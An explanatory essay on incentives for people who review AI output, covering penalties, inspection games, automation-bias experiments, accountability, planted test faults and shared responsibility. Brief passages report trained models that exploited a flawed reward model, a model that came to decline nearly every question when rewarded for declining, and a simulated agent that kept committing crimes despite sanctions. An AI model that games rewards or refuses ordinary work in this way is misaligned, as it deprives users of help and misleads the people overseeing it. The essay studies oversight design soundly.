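*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a more general model, in which a worker can also do the job by hand. There too, the gain from verifying the AI's work shrinks in proportion to its failure rate. A better AI can lower the quality of work from people who are bad at verifying, because they may stop doing the job themselves. As an illustration, the paper fits the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got every finding right in 44.7% of cases when working alone and in 39.5% with the AI's help, which cut the time spent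 by about a third. The fitted model implies that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. One person's results are weak evidence, but if *d* were 0.09 instead of 0.5, every penalty in the table would have to be more than five times as large.

It is sometimes reasonable for a reviewer to stop checking. By Learned Hand's formula, a check is worth its cost only if p × d × L > c, where *p* is the chance that an output is bad, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches the fault, *L* is the harm it would do, and *c* is the cost of the check. If c/d is $10 and one output in 100,000 is bad, the harm must exceed $1 million. Stopping may therefore be right for a reviewer of routine billing letters but wrong for a reviewer of drug doses. To give a reviewer the same incentive as society, the penalty for a missed fault should equal L/t, where *t* is the share of missed faults that are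 traced. If half are traced, the penalty should be twice the harm.

### When the penalty exceeds what the overseer owns

Few people could pay $2 million. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose. In the running example, a reviewer with $30,000 stops checking once fewer than one output in 1,500 is bad, even if a court could order her to pay more.

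Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish people who can't pay from people who escape detection. A larger fine can make up for weak detection, but it has no further effect on someone who has no money left to lose. Better logs help in both cases. If they raised *t* from 0.5 to 1, the reviewer with $30,000 would keep checking until the rate of bad outputs fell to one in 3,000.

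The law can also cap a penalty below what a person or company could afford. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) considers firms that contract to pay clients if their human oversight fails. Because clients can't always prove a failure, the promised sum must exceed the loss to compensate them fully. But Bauer says that American courts enforce little beyond compensation, while English courts can enforce more if the sum is proportionate to a legitimate interest. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has yet recognised keeping human oversight effective as such an interest.

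Shavell's own analysis offers some support for personal liability. Under strict liability, people pay for any harm they cause, so care only lowers their chance of paying. Under a negligence rule, people who take proper care owe nothing. This stronger incentive can lead even someone whose assets are smaller than the harm to take full care. In the example, if a reviewer who can prove that she checked is safe from any penalty, checking saves her p × t × F, and the penalty needed falls by half. (This assumes that a court doesn't ask whether a check would have found the fault.) That is a modest improvement, because going from one bad output in 1,000 to one in 100,000 multiplies the penalty by a hundred. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, adds that the comparison between the two rules depends on whether care takes money or effort. A reviewer's care is mostly effort, as Shavell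 assumed.

A professional can also lose more than her savings. If a medical licence adds $100,000 a year to a doctor's income for another 20 years, losing it could cost her up to $2 million. But licensing boards seldom take away a licence over one missed fault. If they did so for one traced miss in a hundred, the threat would be equivalent in the model to a $20,000 penalty for each traced miss. Prison can deter even people with no money, though Shavell notes that it is costly for society.

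### When the party being checked responds

So far, *p* has been a fixed property of the AI. But if a vendor can make its product better or worse, *p* depends partly on how often the vendor expects somebody to check. Economists study this as an inspection game.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, gives the example of speeding drivers and the police. Police patrol more when people speed and less when they don't, so a driver can't treat the police as a fixed probability, the way someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat rain, which doesn't depend on umbrellas. Tsebelis calls the mistake of treating an opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island.

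In a hypothetical example, a vendor of AI-written reports saves *g* = $100 each time it skips its own testing, and a skipped test always leaves a serious fault. If the client's reviewer catches the fault, the vendor pays a penalty *P* of $1,000. If she misses it, the vendor pays nothing, and she may have to pay *F*.

If the reviewer checked every report, the vendor would always test, because cutting corners would cost it $500 on average. She would then find nothing and stop checking, so the vendor would start cutting corners, and she would have a reason to check again. The only stable outcome is for both to mix their choices at rates that leave the other side indifferent:

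violation rate = c / (d × t × F)

checking rate = g / (d × P)

With a $20,000 penalty for the reviewer, the vendor cuts corners on one report in 1,000 and the reviewer checks 20% of them. If the client doubles the vendor's penalty to $2,000, the reviewer checks only 10% of reports and the violation rate doesn't change, so slightly more faults get through. If the client instead doubles the reviewer's penalty to $40,000, the violation rate halves and the reviewer still checks 20% of reports.

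A harsher penalty for the vendor lets the reviewer check less, because less checking is then enough to keep the vendor honest. If the reviewer's penalty rises instead, she would check everything at the old violation rate, so the vendor has to commit fewer violations before she will check less. Tsebelis concludes that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the incentives of whoever does the monitoring.

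This advice has a weakness in companies, because someone also has to check the overseers. Tsebelis applies the game to hierarchies and finds that harsher penalties for subordinates let their superiors check on them less often, but don't improve the subordinates' behaviour. A supervisor who raises *F* for reviewers may therefore audit them less, which lowers *t* and cancels the effect of the larger penalty.

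The game requires each side to adjust to the other and to prefer a different action depending on what the other does. Tsebelis shows that neither side needs much sophistication, because the same rates emerge if both drift towards whatever has worked better. The reviewer must also be free to check less. If software forces her to check a random 20% of reports properly, a penalty on the vendor of just over $1,000 removes its reason to cut corners. Companies can control how many reports a reviewer opens more easily than how carefully she reads them.

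In laboratory experiments, people behave partly as the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, found that harsher punishment for theft reduced inspections but also reduced theft, which should have stayed at 50% according to the theory. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015), stronger incentives for inspectors reduced theft and increased inspections. Penalties seem to influence the people who face them more than the theory predicts, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to penalise overseers.

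A company that sees only how many faults a reviewer reports faces another difficulty. She might report none because she isn't checking, or because the vendor knows she checks carefully and so avoids faults. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* shows that when different levels of effort produce the same count, the employer can induce only the lowest of those levels. Harsher punishment for offenders can then reduce deterrence.

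### Vendors, development teams and trained models

A vendor fits the inspection game best because it saves money by skimping, learns from rejected work how often the client checks, and can change its behaviour within weeks. A development team fits less well. It might skip tests before a deadline if reviewers usually approve its releases with little checking, but it makes far fewer decisions than a vendor delivering thousands of reports, and its members may also suffer if the product fails.

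Tsebelis's game applies to a trained model only while the developer uses the overseers' verdicts to train it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets up such a game between two models, a "solver" that writes code and an "auditor" that looks for bugs in it. In its equations, as in Tsebelis's, a stronger penalty on the solver weakens the auditor's incentive to look. But models change gradually during training and may never settle at the equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues used a third program to keep adjusting the rewards. The share of the solver's submissions that were wrong then fell from 62% to 29%, while under fixed rewards it stayed around 60%. They trained each version only once, and on a separate set of problems the improved solver declined to answer much more often.

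For models in training, frequent audits with small penalties also seem to work better than rare audits with large ones. In the checking inequality, doubling the penalty offsets halving the chance of facing it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar trade-off by penalizing small models for answers that a flawed reward model overrated, varying the audit rate while keeping the expected penalty constant. With audits of 20% of answers, AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 71.4% of the time. With audits of 2% and penalties ten times as large, the figure was 67.2%, barely better than the 66.6% without audits. Part of the reason is specific to training, since a few very large penalties dominate the model's updates. The result doesn't show that people respond the same way.

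A sanction may have no effect on the behaviour of a model already in use. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one AI agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. The agent's profile included an instruction to create conflict, which the sanctions didn't change.

Many faults don't fit the game under any of these descriptions. If a finished model misreads a rare rash because its training data contained too few examples, nobody chose the error, and the model won't make it less often because doctors are checking. In that case *p* doesn't depend on what the reviewer does, and the simple inequality applies. Penalising the reviewer can at best get the fault caught, whereas in the inspection game it can also prevent the fault.

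### Rejecting to be safe

A reviewer's third option is to reject an output without checking it. Suppose the penalty is 1 for wrongly rejecting a good output and 9 for wrongly approving a bad one. If the output has a probability *b* of being bad, her expected penalty is 9*b* for approving it and 1 − *b* for rejecting it. The two are equal at *b* = 0.1, so without further information she should reject anything with more than a 10% chance of being bad.

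That is sensible if the penalties match the real harm. If her employer raises the penalty for wrong approvals to 99, she will reject any output with more than a 1% chance of being bad. If 1,000 outputs each have a 5% chance of being bad, she will reject them all, losing about 950 good outputs to stop about 50 bad ones. At the original values, this does about 950 units of harm, compared with about 450 if she had approved everything.

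The larger penalty also may not make her check. She will check only if checking costs her less than any other way of avoiding the penalty. If she isn't penalized for wrong rejections, she can avoid the penalty for wrong approvals by rejecting everything, and no increase in that penalty will persuade her to spend $5 on a check. The employer has to penalize wrong rejections too, which requires someone to review a sample of what she rejects.

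Doctors' experience suggests that this kind of caution is common. In a 2005 survey by Studdert and colleagues, 93% of 824 Pennsylvania specialists in fields with a high risk of lawsuits said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary tests. Doctors who dislike malpractice law have a reason to exaggerate, but the figure is very high. Similarly, when Agarwal and colleagues rewarded a model for declining to answer, it ended up declining almost everything.

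In many companies, managers put the opposite pressure on reviewers by counting how many cases they clear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the system not harm the careers of reviewers measured this way. This is sensible as long as the company doesn't also let reviewers avoid blame by rejecting cases without consequence.

Reviewers can also protect themselves with paperwork. Suppose again that one output in 1,000 is bad and that the reviewer has $30,000 to lose. A $5 check lowers her expected penalty by $7.50, so she checks. But suppose that for $1 she can paste in a paragraph describing a careful review, which halves the chance that anyone will blame her for a missed fault. That also lowers her expected penalty by $7.50. A real check would then lower it by only another $3.75, less than the check costs, so she stops checking. A rule that requires written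 reasons can therefore reduce checking if reasons are easy to invent, and a language model can now write them in seconds. A log of which files she opened and for how long is harder to fake.

### Penalising the company or the person

The economic case for company liability depends as much on the company's control over the system as on its money. A reviewer can only decide how hard to look, while her employer can buy a better model, redesign the screen so that checks take less time, train her to recognise faults, and keep better logs. These changes affect *p*, *c*, *d* and *t* in the inequality. Shavell argues that extending liability to a second party reduces risk to the extent that the second party has assets at stake and can control the first party's actions. Most employers of reviewers meet both conditions.

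Volume also makes a company easier to deter than an individual reviewer. If one output in 100,000 is bad, a reviewer who handles 75,000 cases a year will see less than one bad output a year on average and may reasonably ignore the risk. A company that processes ten million cases will have about 100 bad outputs and can compare their cost with the price of a fix.

Companies can also cause more harm than they can pay for. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A small AI developer selling to hospitals could be in the same position. A government could require a minimum level of assets, but this would also exclude small firms that could easily cover the harm they are likely to cause.

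Compulsory insurance is less exclusive, but its effect depends on what insurers can observe. If they can observe a customer's precautions, they can charge careless customers more. If they can't, insurance weakens the incentive to take care, as *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also finds. In Shavell's 1986 model, people take no care at all if they must have full cover and insurers can't observe their care. An insurer can check whether a hospital keeps review logs much more easily than whether a particular radiologist was paying attention. This is a good reason to insure the hospital and base the premium on its review process. Cover may be hard to get, however. Bauer discusses exclusions for generative AI that appeared in liability insurance in January 2026 and could leave providers with only their own capital to back their promises.

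Defenders of personal liability can reasonably reply that a fine on the company reaches the reviewer only through managers who can't see how carefully she reads. In theory, how liability is split between employer and employee shouldn't matter if both can pay and bargain freely, since the company could pass the right share of any fine on to her. In practice, the company can't pass on more than she owns or base her pay on care it doesn't observe. Some penalty on her personally may therefore be useful even if the company pays for most of the harm.

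A company may also treat fines as a cost of doing business. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as the price of being allowed to. A doctor who could lose her licence has a stronger reason to refuse to sign 300 cases a day than an employer that has budgeted for the fines. This helps only if she can risk refusing, since an employer can replace a reviewer who won't keep up.

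A company can keep the personal penalty affordable by planting faults as gold questions. Suppose it plants a fault in one case in 100, always of a kind that a careful reviewer would catch, and records whether the reviewer catches it. For these cases *d* and *t* are both 1, so a penalty of just over $500, or the loss of a bonus of that size, is enough to make a check that costs $5 worthwhile. This figure stays the same however reliable the AI becomes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises the more drastic possibility that organisations might rationally hold back investment in an AI's reliability to keep people gathering information for themselves. Planted faults preserve some of the same incentive without exposing customers to a worse system, if the company removes the faults before anyone acts on them. But they reward a reviewer only for finding the kinds of fault that the company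 already knows how to plant.

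## Does being held accountable make people check AI more carefully?

The checking inequality assumes that a reviewer weighs the effort of a check against the penalty she risks by skipping it. Real reviewers may not do this, particularly after a machine has been right several hundred times in a row. Psychologists have been testing since the 1990s whether accountability makes people check automated advice, and their results are much more mixed than most advocates of human oversight assume.

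### How a helpful machine makes people miss things

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking other evidence. It can lead to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it.

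*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified version of a pilot's job. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that signaled when to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

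The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. Almost a quarter followed all six, although they could have seen that the aid was wrong by glancing at the gauges or the map.

Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89% compared with 84% for students without it. A company that looked only at average performance would keep the aid and might not notice that its staff now missed many of the problems the aid didn't flag.

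The students guessed that the machine announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. So people can know that a machine makes mistakes, even overestimate how many, and still not check it.

Errors were more common among students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility". This correlation doesn't establish that a lost sense of responsibility caused the errors, because the students answered the question after the task, and someone who had relied on the aid throughout would naturally agree. If people do stop checking because the machine seems to be in charge, making them responsible again might fix the problem.

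Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss evidence that wrong AI advice lowers radiologists' accuracy at every level of experience. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists advice that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Familiarity with technology may not help. Monash University's *AI blind spot* reports that teachers who described themselves as technologically confident were among the least likely to challenge a harsh grade from an AI.

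### Telling people they will have to answer for their decisions

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides the best evidence that accountability reduces automation bias. Students did a simulated flight task with an imperfect aid, and the experimenters made some of them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer omission and commission errors than students who weren't accountable. Because the experimenters decided who would be accountable, the result doesn't just reflect careful people feeling more accountable.

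A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates tried to identify enemies in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes than those with the better one, but only when they weren't held accountable. If the experimenters divided the students evenly, each combination of aid and accountability had only 13 people. People using an aid that is wrong 40% of the time are also constantly reminded to check it, unlike people using a good AI system.

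Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that in earlier experiments a researcher acted as an authority figure and stayed in the room, which few reviewers experience. Wilkins had 40 people play a simulation game with an automated partner and led half of them to expect an interview afterwards. The two groups shared different amounts of resources and got different scores, so expecting an interview seems to have affected behaviour even with no authority figure present. But sharing resources is different from checking an AI's work, and Wilkins had told the other half that nobody was collecting data, so they were held even less accountable than people usually are.

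Assigning accountability to professional pilots, however, had no significant effect on their performance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The researchers found afterwards that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation had double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same link between feeling accountable and checking among students.

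Even if pilots who feel accountable check their instruments more, the feeling may not be the cause. Conscientious pilots probably do both, whatever they are told, and a pilot who had just checked everything might be readier to say that she felt accountable. Professional pilots may also have already felt so accountable for a safe flight that an experimenter's instructions added little. Simulator studies of professionals tend to be small, so they can easily miss a moderate effect.

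The pilots also tended to falsely remember warning signs that they would have expected but that had never appeared. This is a problem for any system that relies on overseers' later explanations, because an honest reviewer may describe evidence she never saw. A log of what was on her screen would be more reliable than her account.

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested an instruction much closer to what the law now requires of employers in *Check the box!*. They analysed the choices of 93 people, most of them students, who had to pick five of ten job applicants using a dashboard with an AI-generated assessment of each. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one in each of two rounds. A control group got only basic information about the dashboard. The experimenters told a second group that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check. They told a third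 group that European data protection law obliged them to verify the assessments, that the decision was their responsibility, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning.

People in the responsibility group felt more responsible, scoring 3.50 out of 5 compared with 2.64 in the control group, but they didn't check significantly more. In the first round, they opened an average of 10.5 detailed pages about applicants, compared with 8.3 in the control group and 15.2 in the group warned about errors. The warning made a statistically significant difference, but only on some measures of checking.

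The responsibility instruction could still have had a useful effect that the experiment was too small to detect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in pages runs from about four fewer than the control group to eight more, and eight more would have nearly doubled their checking. All three groups also picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. Still, Kupfer and colleagues have shown that people can accept responsibility for a decision without doing much more to verify it. Telling them that the system makes mistakes seems to be at least as useful and is easy to do.

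### Checking text written by a language model

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments involving 1,370 people. Participants imagined themselves in office jobs and reviewed AI-written material that contained planted errors. In one experiment, they checked four social media posts for a clothes shop. One post falsely stated that the shop was open 24 hours a day, and another promised free shipping on every order, when the offer applied only to orders above $50. Participants in the high-accountability group had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Those in the low-accountability group had to do only a basic check, and the posts could go straight to the client.

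Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, which in this study means deliberately not checking. Complacent participants were more likely to accept the two wrong posts, but no more likely to accept the two correct ones. Le and Kunz conclude that lack of accountability is the main cause of complacency about AI.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The main analysis uses how accountable people felt, which the experimenters didn't control, instead of comparing how often the two groups accepted wrong posts. The prospect of a manager's review raised felt accountability only from 5.63 to 6.07 on a seven-point scale. Each additional point was associated with 0.30 points less complacency, so even if that association were entirely causal, the prospect of review would have reduced complacency by only about 0.13 points. Once the analysis accounted for complacency,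 feeling accountable had no significant further effect on whether people accepted the wrong posts, and for the post about free shipping, the estimated effect was to increase acceptance.

Another experiment concerned a customer's refund and varied how complex and busy the job was. The link between low accountability and complacency was clear only when the job was both complex and busy. This could mean that accountability matters most for overworked reviewers. But the participants had only read that they had other urgent tasks. Someone who really has 300 cases to get through may be just as willing to check but not have the time.

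### Small bonuses and extra typing

The largest of these experiments tested pay instead of the duty to explain. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Beside each table was a figure supposedly extracted by an AI but actually chosen by the researchers, and the participants had to say whether it was right. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

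Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of their basic pay of £1.95, if their accuracy was in the top 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy. A participant with an average chance of winning could expect to earn 7.5 pence from it, for a task that took roughly nine minutes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small prize for the best performers doesn't improve checking, but much weaker evidence about a bonus that a careful worker could count on.

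Beck and colleagues suggest that the participants may already have been doing their best, and the kinds of error the participants caught support this. They corrected 82% of figures with a spelling error, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table. But they corrected only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules about which emissions count. More money was unlikely to help with those errors, because the participants would have needed to learn some accounting first.

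The researchers also required half of the participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's figure. This small extra effort made people reject fewer figures. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. It was slightly higher in the raw results (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared in the fuller analysis.

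Those two kinds of mistake are rarely equally dangerous. Rejecting a correct emissions figure wastes a few minutes, while approving a wrong drug dose could kill someone. Many review systems let people approve with one click but require a written reason for a rejection, which probably nudges reviewers towards approval. A company could require the same effort for both or, as Beck and colleagues suggest, have one person flag errors and another correct them.

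People's attitudes to AI mattered more than either change. About a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about AI. Those who were sceptical of it caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Attitude to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Scepticism was not randomly assigned, so sceptics may differ in other ways, such as reading more carefully in general. But the result suggests that employers may be making a mistake if they choose their most enthusiastic AI users as reviewers.

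### Answering for the process or for the result

Under process accountability, a reviewer answers for how she reached a decision, and under outcome accountability, for how it turned out. A reviewer who reads every file but misses one well-hidden fault does well on process and badly on outcome. If she approves every file unread, she does badly on process, but she does well on outcome if the system makes no mistakes that day.

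Older research mostly favours process accountability. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that people who expected to justify how they made their judgements became better calibrated, meaning the probabilities they gave more closely matched how often they were right. Outcome accountability did not have this benefit. One plausible reason is that pressure to get the right answer makes people anxious without helping them find it.

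The advantage of process accountability may be limited to fairly simple problems. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, found that it led to better judgements when people could add up the clues one by one, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Many AI faults involve this kind of dependence, such as recommending a dose that is safe by itself but dangerous with another drug the patient takes.

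Over longer periods, outcome accountability can work better than process accountability. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. Accountable forecasters beat those who weren't accountable. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy beat those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, those held accountable for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others.

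Le and Kunz also favour judging people on outcomes. In their last experiment, participants reviewed an AI-written letter that wrongly blamed a customer's power supply for a faulty television. If participants expected the company to judge them on whether they followed its procedure, the complacent ones were more inclined to trust wrong output. If they expected to be judged on results, complacency made no significant difference. Le and Kunz argue that following a procedure can give people a false sense that they have been careful. This is a danger with checklists, though the experiment again relied on a short imaginary scenario.

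These findings are easier to reconcile when we consider how often people learn whether they were right. The forecasters eventually learned the outcome of every question. A reviewer who sees 300 cases a day from a system with one serious fault in 1,000 encounters a fault about once every three days, and may never hear about the ones she misses. Her employer can't learn much about her from outcomes that rare, so it has to judge her mainly on process, such as which files she opened, or find a way to produce more outcomes.

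### What the reviewer thinks her boss wants to hear

Accountability can also make thinking worse. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability encourages self-critical thought only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion. They must expect the audience to be well informed, to have a legitimate reason to ask, and to care about both accuracy and how they reached their view. They must also not know the audience's views.

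When people know the opinion of the audience they must answer to, they tend to save effort by agreeing with it. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked students for their views on controversial issues. Students shifted towards the audience's opinion if they knew it, and thought in more complex ways if they didn't. Students who had committed to a view before learning they would have to justify it put their effort into defending it.

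Wilkins remarks that an unknown audience is unlikely in real workplaces, where people usually answer to managers or others they know. If a reviewer's manager complains whenever the queue gets long, the reviewer knows what the manager wants, and holding her more closely to account may simply produce more approvals. People who are held accountable after they have committed themselves can end up defending their position, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did when they stood by ChatGPT's invented cases after the other side challenged them.

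Thinking harder doesn't always improve judgment, either. Tetlock and Boettger found in another 1989 study that accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant information when making predictions. A reviewer who conscientiously reads an AI's long justification for its recommendation may likewise be swayed by irrelevant details.

A company can at least ask the reviewer for her own judgement before showing her the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs that force people to think, including this one, and found that they reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. Participants liked those designs least. They also take more time, so a company that bought an AI system to save time may be reluctant to use them.

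### From an hour in a laboratory to a year on the job

Most of these participants were students or online workers with little to lose. Real reviewers may have a licence, a salary and a patient to worry about, so the experiments could easily underestimate the effect of accountability at work.

Other differences suggest the opposite. Skitka's students spent just over an hour on the flight task. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts, and people may stop taking an instruction seriously within a week. In Anthropic's test, people became much less likely to refuse a dangerous command during a single session. The forecasting tournament is the encouraging exception, but forecasters keep getting new and interesting questions, whereas a reviewer may see the same kind of prescription all day.

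The older experiments also made checking unusually easy. A student could verify the aid's instruction by glancing at a gauge that was never wrong, so in terms of the checking inequality, the check took very little effort and almost always revealed the fault. To verify a language model's summary of a medical history, a doctor has to read the history, and even then may not spot what the summary left out. Accountability may well persuade people to glance at a gauge without persuading them to spend ten minutes on a harder check.

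Accountability probably makes people check somewhat more when the check is quick and they know from the start that they will answer for accuracy. None of the experiments on automated advice tested the case that matters most as AI systems improve, which is a reviewer in the sixth month of working with a system that is right 999 times in 1,000.

### Planting errors in live work

Planted faults, the reviewer's equivalent of gold questions, could also help a company study such a reviewer and perhaps keep her alert. Airport security has used them for many years in a technique called threat image projection. While an officer views X-rays of passengers' bags, the software occasionally inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb. The officer learns afterwards that the threat was a test, and the software records how many of these test threats she catches.

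There is good reason to expect this to help, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in 100 did. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), by Wolfe and colleagues, found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback partly remedied the problem, helping people keep finding rare targets afterwards.

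Research on automated aids also offers some support for training. Kupfer and colleagues summarise several experiments in which people relied less on a system after encountering its errors in training. They also describe a study by Skitka and colleagues, mainly about crews of two, in which teaching people about automation bias worked better than prompting them to verify. But in Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants did no better on later tables if the AI's first three figures were all wrong. Apparently nobody told them about those errors, which suggests that training with errors needs feedback to be of much use.

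Suppose a reviewer handles 300 cases a day and her employer plants a fault in one case in 100. She will see about 60 planted faults in four working weeks. If she catches 42 of them, or 70%, her true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between about 58% and 82%. That estimate is precise enough to identify someone who has stopped checking, but not to rank two fairly careful reviewers.

Planting faults at this rate would do less to keep her alert. If one case in 1,000 contains a real fault, the planted ones raise the total only to about 1.1%, close to the rate at which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets. To raise it to 10%, the employer would have to make almost one case in ten a fake and pay her to check them. Occasional short sessions with many faults and immediate feedback would probably keep her in practice more cheaply.

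It is harder to show that drills make the public safer. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although threat image projection had been in use for years. Testers carried some of the items on their bodies, and training screeners to read images of bags couldn't have helped them find those. Even so, a good score on planted images doesn't guarantee that a checkpoint works.

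Drills would also test accountability much better than a laboratory can. A hospital could tell a random half of its reviewers that they will have to explain their decisions on a sample of cases, and compare how many planted faults each half catches over six months. The results would also help show who should be held accountable for missed faults. If only one reviewer misses most of them, she may be careless or badly trained, but if nearly all reviewers do, the job is probably impossible to do well in the time available, and whoever designed it should have to explain why.

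## What happens when many overseers share responsibility

Workplaces where a mistake could kill someone typically have more than one person monitor an automated system (*Redundant Automation Monitoring*, 2018), because a second person ought to catch faults that the first misses.

Adding overseers can go wrong in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy. Each overseer may make less effort because the others are also checking. They may all check carefully and miss the same fault. After an accident, nobody may be able to work out who should answer for it.

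### Waiting for someone else to act

People often feel less responsible for acting when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom, then heard a recording that sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% reported the seizure before it ended, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were.

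The murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 prompted this research. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) points out that there turned out to be no evidence for newspapers' claims that almost 40 neighbours had watched without calling the police.

Each group in the experiment contained only one real participant, so the results measure how likely an individual is to help, not how likely the victim is to get help. If all the bystanders had been real and had acted independently at those rates, someone would have reported the seizure about 85% of the time with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five. Extra bystanders would have left the victim's chances about the same. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, watched security footage of 219 real street conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and somebody was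 more likely to intervene when the crowd was larger.

Diekmann (1985) modeled diffusion of responsibility as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Suppose several reviewers notice that a chatbot is giving dangerous advice about a drug. Everyone gains *b* if at least one of them reports it, and each person who reports it loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. A lone reviewer would always report the problem, but each reviewer in a group would rather leave it to someone else.

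Assume that *n* people decide at the same moment and that each reports with probability *p*. Anyone who reports ends up with b − c. Anyone who stays silent gets *b*, unless the other n − 1 people are silent too. The two choices are equally attractive when

(1 − p)^(n − 1) = c/b

Each person therefore stays silent with probability (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)), and the chance that they all do is

P(nobody acts) = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

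If acting costs one fifth of what each person gains, the results are as follows.

| People who could act | Chance that any one of them acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

In theory, then, a report becomes less likely as the team grows, although the chance of silence never exceeds c/b, which is 20% here.

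In experiments, large groups do much better than the theory predicts. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once, in groups of three, 15, 39 or about 100. If anyone volunteered, everyone in the group got €10, but each volunteer paid either €5 or €8. The theory predicts that 48% of groups of 15 would have no volunteer at the lower cost, and 79% at the higher one. But every group of 15 or more had at least one. Only the groups of three often lacked one, with a volunteer in 67% of groups at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. The large groups wasted money instead. In the group of 103, about 22 people each paid €5 when one volunteer would have been enough.

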